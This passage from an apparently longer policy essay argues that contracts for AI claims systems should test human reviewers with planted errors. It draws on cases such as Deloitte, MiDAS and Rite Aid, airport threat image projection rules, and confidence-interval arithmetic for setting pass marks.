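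The template's requirement for human review is weaker. The consultant must conduct "quality assurance checks" to ensure that AI outputs are accurate and reliable, but the template specifies no reviewer, method or acceptable error rate. The consultant must keep records of the systems it used, the scope of their use and the data they handled, but not of who checked the outputs or what they found. If a consultant showed that it had carried out checks, as Deloitte could have in 2025, an agency using the new terms would still have to argue from the errors that those checks were not good enough. The word "ensure" makes that argument easier, but the agency can make it only after somebody has found an error.

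The reforms extend beyond one panel of consultants. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* scheduled similar clauses for the government's standard contracts in early 2026. The employment department also has a framework under which organisations apply to use AI in delivering services on its behalf. In December 2025, officials told senators that the finance department was reviewing Deloitte's listing as an approved supplier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

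### What the pattern supports

The table sorts the cases by the main weakness in human review, based on the available evidence. PxDx could also belong with the cases with uninformed reviewers if its doctors never saw patients' records, and MiDAS later had reviewers who missed many errors.

| Main weakness | Case | Who exposed the problem | Status of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review required | MiDAS | Claimants, their lawyers and state auditors | State reviews and audits |
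| Review promised but not resourced | PxDx | Journalists | Press reports and allegations, which Cigna disputes |
| Reviewers uninformed | Rite Aid | The press and the FTC | A regulator's allegations, settled without trial |
| Reviewers possibly powerless | nH Predict | Patients, families and Senate investigators | Allegations, which UnitedHealth disputes |
| Review that worked too late | Deloitte | An outside academic | Largely agreed by both parties |

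In all of these cases, the public first learned of the problem from something other than a routine test of the reviewers. Organisations may still find such problems through their own tests without the public hearing about them. An insurer that finds its reviewers miss half the errors will probably hire more reviewers or fix the screen without publicising the result. CMS's early letters to the WISeR companies became public only because a campaign group sued for them.

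The same problem affects any conclusion about contract wording. Suppose 95 per cent of contracts for such systems have only general wording on human review, or none. Even if wording made no difference to the outcome, five failed deployments picked at random would all lack specific terms about 77 per cent of the time. Nobody knows the true percentage, but Kim and Kesari found few provisions on fairness and accountability in state contracts, so specific terms on human review are probably rare. To learn whether specific terms help, a researcher would need to compare similar systems bought with and without them, including systems that never made the news.

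A handful of failures is enough to show that a buyer can't assume a trained reviewer will catch even errors that someone could find with a library catalogue or a phone call. By Deloitte's own account, trained people who had been told to check AI output against its sources did check it and still passed false citations to a client. In Michigan, 44 per cent of the fraud findings made with some employee involvement were wrong.

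The cases also differ in what would have helped. More reviewer hours might have helped at Cigna, if the reported review times are right. They would have done little at Rite Aid, where employees could compare two faces in a moment but needed to know that the match could be false. Michigan needed to change its rule about missing questionnaires before adding people to apply it.

Most of the later requirements cover whether a person checks, but few cover how well the check must work. Michigan promised double-checking, California requires a clinician to decide, and Australia's template requires quality assurance, but none of them sets a share of errors that the person must catch. The Rite Aid settlement goes further. It lets the company keep using a biometric system only if it can control the risks to customers, which would be hard to show without counting false matches.

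## Contract terms that test whether review works

A buyer can set the missing standard itself by specifying in the contract what share of errors reviewers must catch. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends replacing nominal claims about a human in the loop with "explicit tests of reviewing power". The contract must also give reviewers a fair chance of catching the required share.

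### Rewriting a weak requirement

Suppose an insurer's draft contract for an AI claims system contains only the sentence "The system shall support human oversight." A vendor could comply with a button that flags a case for later. The insurer could rule this out by requiring that a trained claims examiner decide a claim before any letter refusing it goes out. The examiner could still decide from a score alone, so the insurer adds the documents her screen must show. It also limits her caseload to give her time to read them, and lets her reject a recommendation without a manager's signature. Because she could still miss most of the errors, the insurer adds a minimum share of errors that examiners must catch, reports that show whether they reach it, and a remedy if they don't.

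The table divides the finished requirement between the vendor and an insurer that employs its own reviewers. The figures are illustrative.

| Term | Vendor's duty | Insurer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and reviewer | Hold every refusal letter until a reviewer decides | Assign trained claims examiners |
| Information | Show the policy, the claimant's documents and the grounds for the recommendation on one screen | Let reviewers phone the claimant or the clinic |
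| Caseload | Log the time spent on each claim | Give no reviewer more than 70 claims a day |
| Override | Cancel the letter and send the reviewer's decision to the payment system | Require no manager's approval |
| Detection | Build a way to plant errors and remove them safely | Test every quarter whether reviewers catch at least 70 per cent of planted wrong refusals and overturn at most 2 per cent of correct ones |
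| Reporting | Export the results and logs each month | Send them to a named official who can suspend the system |
| Remedy | Fix faults in the screen or override within 30 days, or lose 10 per cent of the fee until a retest | Cut the caseload, retrain reviewers or suspend the system until a retest |

A maximum caseload is better than a minimum time per claim. A reviewer can meet a minimum time by leaving the file open. A cap of 70 claims in seven working hours gives her an average of six minutes per claim, and she can spend two on a plain case and fifteen on a hard one. The insurer should also limit how long she works without a break. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, cites a study in which airport screeners detected fewer threats after ten minutes when their workload was high. Reading claims is a different task from searching X-ray images, so the insurer would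 have to find its own limit.

The required detection rate should depend on the share of wrong refusals the insurer will accept. If 5 per cent of recommended refusals are wrong and the insurer will accept 1.5 per cent, reviewers must catch 70 per cent of the errors. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that such thresholds are hard to set when nobody has a ground truth for "safe enough". That difficulty remains, but stating the 1.5 per cent figure at least lets claimants and regulators dispute it. The limit on overturning correct refusals stops reviewers from reaching 70 per cent by overturning every refusal.

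Because the vendor doesn't manage the insurer's staff, it should guarantee the detection rate only for an acceptance test in which trained reviewers have six minutes per claim. If the rate falls later, the insurer can repeat part of the test with twelve minutes per claim. A much better result would suggest that the problem is the caseload, which is the insurer's responsibility. If the result is just as poor, that would suggest a problem with the screen or the training. A vendor that also supplies the reviewers, as in the two-bid example, can take responsibility for both columns of the table.

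### How a seeded-error test works

A seeded-error test places known wrong outputs among real ones and measures how many the reviewers catch. AESIA's forced-error mode does this in a test environment. Running the test during ordinary work takes more care.

The insurer first collects past recommendations that turned out to be wrong, from appeals, complaints and its own benchmarks. Two experienced examiners independently confirm the right answer to each. The set should roughly reflect how often each kind of error occurs, with some extra examples of rare errors that do great harm. It should also include errors where information is missing. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI checkers. Seven of the errors escaped every system, and all seven were omissions. People may do better, but a test containing only visible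 mistakes wouldn't show whether they do. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) warns that planted errors measure detection only of the kinds somebody thought to plant, so the insurer should add new kinds as appeals reveal them.

To hide the errors, staff copy settled claims, change the names and policy numbers, attach wrong recommendations and release the copies at random over the quarter. They also release copies with correct recommendations, so that reviewers don't assume the recommendation is wrong whenever a file looks familiar. These copies also show how often reviewers overturn correct refusals. If the insurer handles 12,000 claims a month, 60 copies with wrong recommendations and 240 with correct ones make up less than 1 per cent of a quarter's work.

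A planted claim is a copy with no real claimant waiting for a decision, so a missed error harms nobody as long as the letter is never sent. The vendor's software should stop planted claims at the last step, out of the reviewer's sight, and account for every one before the letters print. Putting a false recommendation on a live claim would be more realistic, but a claimant could then lose her payment through a software fault. After the reviewer decides, the screen can show that the claim was planted and whether the decision was right.

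The insurer should fix the scoring rules in advance. A planted error counts as caught if the reviewer's action would have stopped the letter, so approving the letter with a worried comment is a miss. A request for another document counts as a catch if it holds the letter back and concerns the planted error. If the reviewer overturns the refusal for an unrelated reason, the insurer should record that separately, because she may have been guessing.

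### What 45 out of 60 shows

Suppose the reviewers catch 45 of the 60 planted errors, or 75 per cent. The contract requires 70, so this looks like a pass. But a different set of 60 errors would probably have given a somewhat different score. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range of true detection rates that fit the result. With *p* for the share caught, *n* for the number planted and *z* = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, its two ends are

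(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 45 out of 60 this gives 0.735 ± 0.107, or about 63 to 84 per cent. Since 70 per cent lies inside this range, it is not yet clear whether the reviewers reach it.

Planting four times as many errors roughly halves the width of the interval. Catching 180 of 240 gives an interval of about 69 to 80 per cent, which is still not quite enough to show that reviewers meet the required 70 per cent. At the same 75 per cent catch rate, it takes about 324 planted errors to bring the lower end above 70. Reviewers who catch a larger share need far fewer planted errors, and catching 49 of 60 is enough to demonstrate the required rate.

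The contract has to state the pass mark. If it is 42 out of 60, or 70 per cent, a team that really catches only 65 per cent of errors will pass about one time in four. If it is 49, a team that really catches 80 per cent will fail more often than not. A reasonable compromise is to pass the team at 49 or more, fail it at 35 or fewer, where the whole interval lies below 70 per cent, and extend the test by planting more errors if the score falls in between. Each extension gives a poor team another chance to pass by luck, so the contract should limit how many are allowed.

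The formula also treats each planted claim as an independent trial. If most of the misses come from one reviewer or one kind of error, the interval is too narrow.

### What airports have learned

Airports have run a seeded-error test for years. Threat image projection inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screener responds. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners who detected more projected images also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. But screeners found only 79 per cent of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the projected images. The insurer should likewise expect its reviewers to do somewhat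 better on planted claims than on real ones.

Buser and colleagues also calculated how many projected images a fair score requires. Reliability runs from 0, where differences between people's scores are pure chance, to 1, where they are entirely real. Reaching 0.7 took about 100 images per screener. A score that has consequences for the individual should reach at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. If ten claims reviewers share 60 planted errors, each sees about six, so the result measures the team's performance but provides very little information about any one reviewer.

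European law sets detailed rules for the airport test, and the insurer could copy nearly all of them. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), screeners must get no hint that an image is coming and must log in under their own identifier. The system must be able to store their results for at least 12 months, and only authorised people may manage it. If an airport uses complete pictures of bags with threats inside, it should not show a screener the same one twice within 12 months.

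The test has also served as a contract term. Private companies screen passengers at some US airports under contract to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). *Screening Partnership Program* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, describes monthly reviews of each company against the standards in its contract. One standard set an acceptable level for detecting projected images, and a company that missed a standard could face corrective action or lose the contract. A manager quoted in the trade magazine Airport Improvement (2026) says that contractors still lose the contract if they perform worse than TSA, and that their waiting times count too.

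*Aviation Security*, a 2006 GAO report, describes an earlier set of draft measures that paired the detection rate with a false alarm rate. TSA planned to use both in deciding each company's award fee. It had drafted targets for ten of the 14 measures, including equipment upkeep and punctual reports, but not yet for these two. It intended to base those targets on each airport's past results. An insurer that doesn't know what its reviewers can achieve could do the same, though it would risk accepting their current misses as normal.

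Even a long-established test can lapse. GAO's 2016 report *Aviation Security* found that nearly 14 per cent of airports had sent no projection results to TSA's national database in one year. At some airports, the software on TSA's new X-ray machines was incompatible with the test, so staff had turned the test off for an extended period. The insurer's contract should therefore require the planting function to keep working after every upgrade.

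According to the same report, TSA had an outside contractor repeat local covert tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than when local staff ran the tests. The local staff had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. The claims manager, whose own quota may be at fault, shouldn't be the only person who runs the insurer's test. Somebody also has to act on the results. According to HSToday, GAO later found that TSA had improved its covert tests but that its new process for fixing the weaknesses they exposed had not fully worked.

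TSA's purchases of body scanners suggest that the acceptance test should cover operators as well as machines. GAO found that the agency had measured how well its scanners worked without accounting for operators' ability, and recommended evaluating the next generation on the machines and staff together. The Department of Homeland Security agreed.

US clinical laboratories face a comparable test, in which they must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, cite this and the airport test as precedents for planting flaws in the work of AI agents. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI in this way. The paper reports that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

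### Retesting after a change

When reviewers pass a test, the result applies only to the version of the system they used. The contract should therefore list the changes that require a new test, such as a different model, a redesigned screen or a new type of claim. A change notice like the one in the GSA clause can then trigger the retest automatically.

The insurer can't rely on its old planted errors, because the new model may not make the same mistakes. If it has 30 days with both models, it could spend the first ten running the new one on old claims to find its typical mistakes, plant those mistakes for two weeks, and use the remaining days to decide. For a minor version with only 15 days, it could plant 20 errors as an early warning. If reviewers caught only eight, the confidence interval for their catch rate would run from 22 to 61 per cent, entirely below the required rate. Until reviewers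 pass, the insurer should keep the old model or, if the vendor has retired it, lower the caseload.

Zava advises buyers to ask exactly when the evaluation window starts and to check that their testing tools will outlast it. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation dashboard to shut down on 30 November 2026, the same day Anthropic was due to retire one of its models. A buyer using the dashboard to compare that model with its successor would have had to move its tests to another tool in the same weeks.

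### Objections to testing reviewers

The most obvious objection is cost. At six minutes per claim, the 300 planted copies take 30 hours of reviewers' time a quarter, or $1,200 at $40 an hour. If senior examiners at $80 an hour need an hour to prepare each wrong copy and 15 minutes for each correct one, preparation adds $9,600. The total of $10,800 is 7.5 per cent of the reviewers' wages under the more careful of the two bids. The insurer also needs somebody who can design the test, and *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) notes that this takes substantial expertise. The expense is reasonable for refusing medical claims but excessive for a tool that drafts routine emails.

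Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted cases. If the copies are realistic, a reviewer who wants to catch them has to read every file. But in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated a sample of projected images, and 34 per cent of the images looked artificial or showed an unrealistic situation. The share was 65 per cent when the system had projected a weapon onto loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent when it had used a bag. A reviewer could recognise a planted claim just as easily, for instance by phoning the clinic and finding that nobody there knows the patient. The insurer could count a call about the planted fault as a catch and tell the reviewer then that the claim was planted. Pistillo and colleagues accept that such tests probably overstate real detection, so a low score is more informative than a high one. Covert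 checks by outsiders can show how large the overstatement is.

A more serious danger is that managers turn the test into a quota for overrides. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that people who overcorrect for automation bias may become biased against AI outputs. The contract should therefore set no target for how often reviewers disagree with the system. The override rate is still useful as a warning sign. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) compares it with the machine's measured error rate and concludes that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors "is not reviewing". With a 5 per cent error rate, reviewers who catch 70 per cent of the errors and overturn 2 per cent of the correct outputs would override about 5.4 per cent of all recommendations. A rate near zero or near 20 per cent would be a reason to examine their work.

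Small buyers may have no power to demand any of this. The Open Contracting Partnership warns that unrealistic expectations can prolong negotiations or make them fail. A small insurer could give up the withheld fee and the custom planting function but still ask that an override stop the letter and that the vendor let it export the logs. If its licence allows testing, it can use the ordinary channel to enter copies of claims the system is known to get wrong, then cancel them before payment. With 300 claims a month, it would have to spread 60 planted errors over a year to keep them below 2 per cent of the queue. Buyers of the same product could also share their planted errors and combine their results. If a vendor won't even provide the logs, a small buyer can't make up for that with a better test and has to decide whether to accept the risk.

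Reviewers may object to being tricked with planted errors and to having their speed and mistakes logged. Buser and colleagues note that some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. The insurer can reduce the harm by telling reviewers that it plants errors but not when, reporting results for the team, and using individual results only for training. It should keep individual results out of pay decisions, at least until each reviewer has seen far more than six errors. The test can also protect reviewers. If detection falls from 75 per cent at 70 claims a day to 40 per cent at 110, they have evidence against the quota, and a manager will find it harder to blame an individual for a missed error.

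### When another check works better

Case-by-case review is worth its cost when a wrong decision does serious harm that is hard to undo and the reviewer can get information the system doesn't have. For other decisions, the buyer may get more from cheaper checks.

Random sampling suits large numbers of small, reversible decisions, such as sending letters to the right department. If an expert carefully checks 400 outputs a month, the buyer gets a decent estimate of the error rate and can stop the system if that rate rises. Sampling leaves errors in the unchecked outputs uncorrected, which is tolerable when a letter goes to the wrong department but not when a patient is wrongly refused an operation.

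A buyer can also send reviewers only the outputs most likely to be wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, however competent they are. Some systems are much better than others at identifying those outputs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. A buyer who asked only about accuracy would see almost no difference between them, so the solicitation should also ask how much review each bidder's system needs to reach a stated reliability.

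Reviewers should still see some of the cases that the system does not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated payment errors in a US food benefit programme. Even when the AI found every error it was able to detect, reviewing only the flagged cases met the error target in 21 jurisdictions. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised that number to 27. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, but with any flagging system, reviewers who see only flagged cases will miss errors in the cases it fails to flag.

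Automated checks are better where a program can verify the answer from the record, such as whether a claim arrived before the deadline. They don't tire, but they also have to check enough of the record to work. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer that could look up only one line of a company's accounts caught 32 per cent of planted defects, while one with nine lookups caught them all. Using several checkers also helps. Litvak's best system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. Litvak did not count false alarms, but a buyer would have to, because people may need to sort through them.

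Checking an AI agent's work only after it finishes is often too late or too superficial. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch agents' errors and that people must supervise them as they work. Supervising agents is also hard. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks. A buyer may get more protection from limiting what the agent can do, such as by denying it permission to delete records or make payments.

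Appeals work well when the affected people know the facts, notice the harm and can wait for a decision. Michigan's claimants knew better than any reviewer that they hadn't committed fraud, but many didn't receive the notice in time. Appeals can't replace other checks when people don't see the error, and rejected job applicants seldom see it.

Contract terms can't make up for inadequate review, so the insurer should not buy the system if wrong refusals leave people without treatment and its reviewers can't reach the required detection rate at any caseload it can afford. The system may also save too little to be worthwhile. If an examiner needs 15 minutes to decide a claim unaided and 12 to review a recommendation properly, the system saves three minutes per claim, and the value of that time must exceed the cost of the software, the tests and the remaining errors. The insurer could check for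 both problems by running a trial with planted errors before signing.
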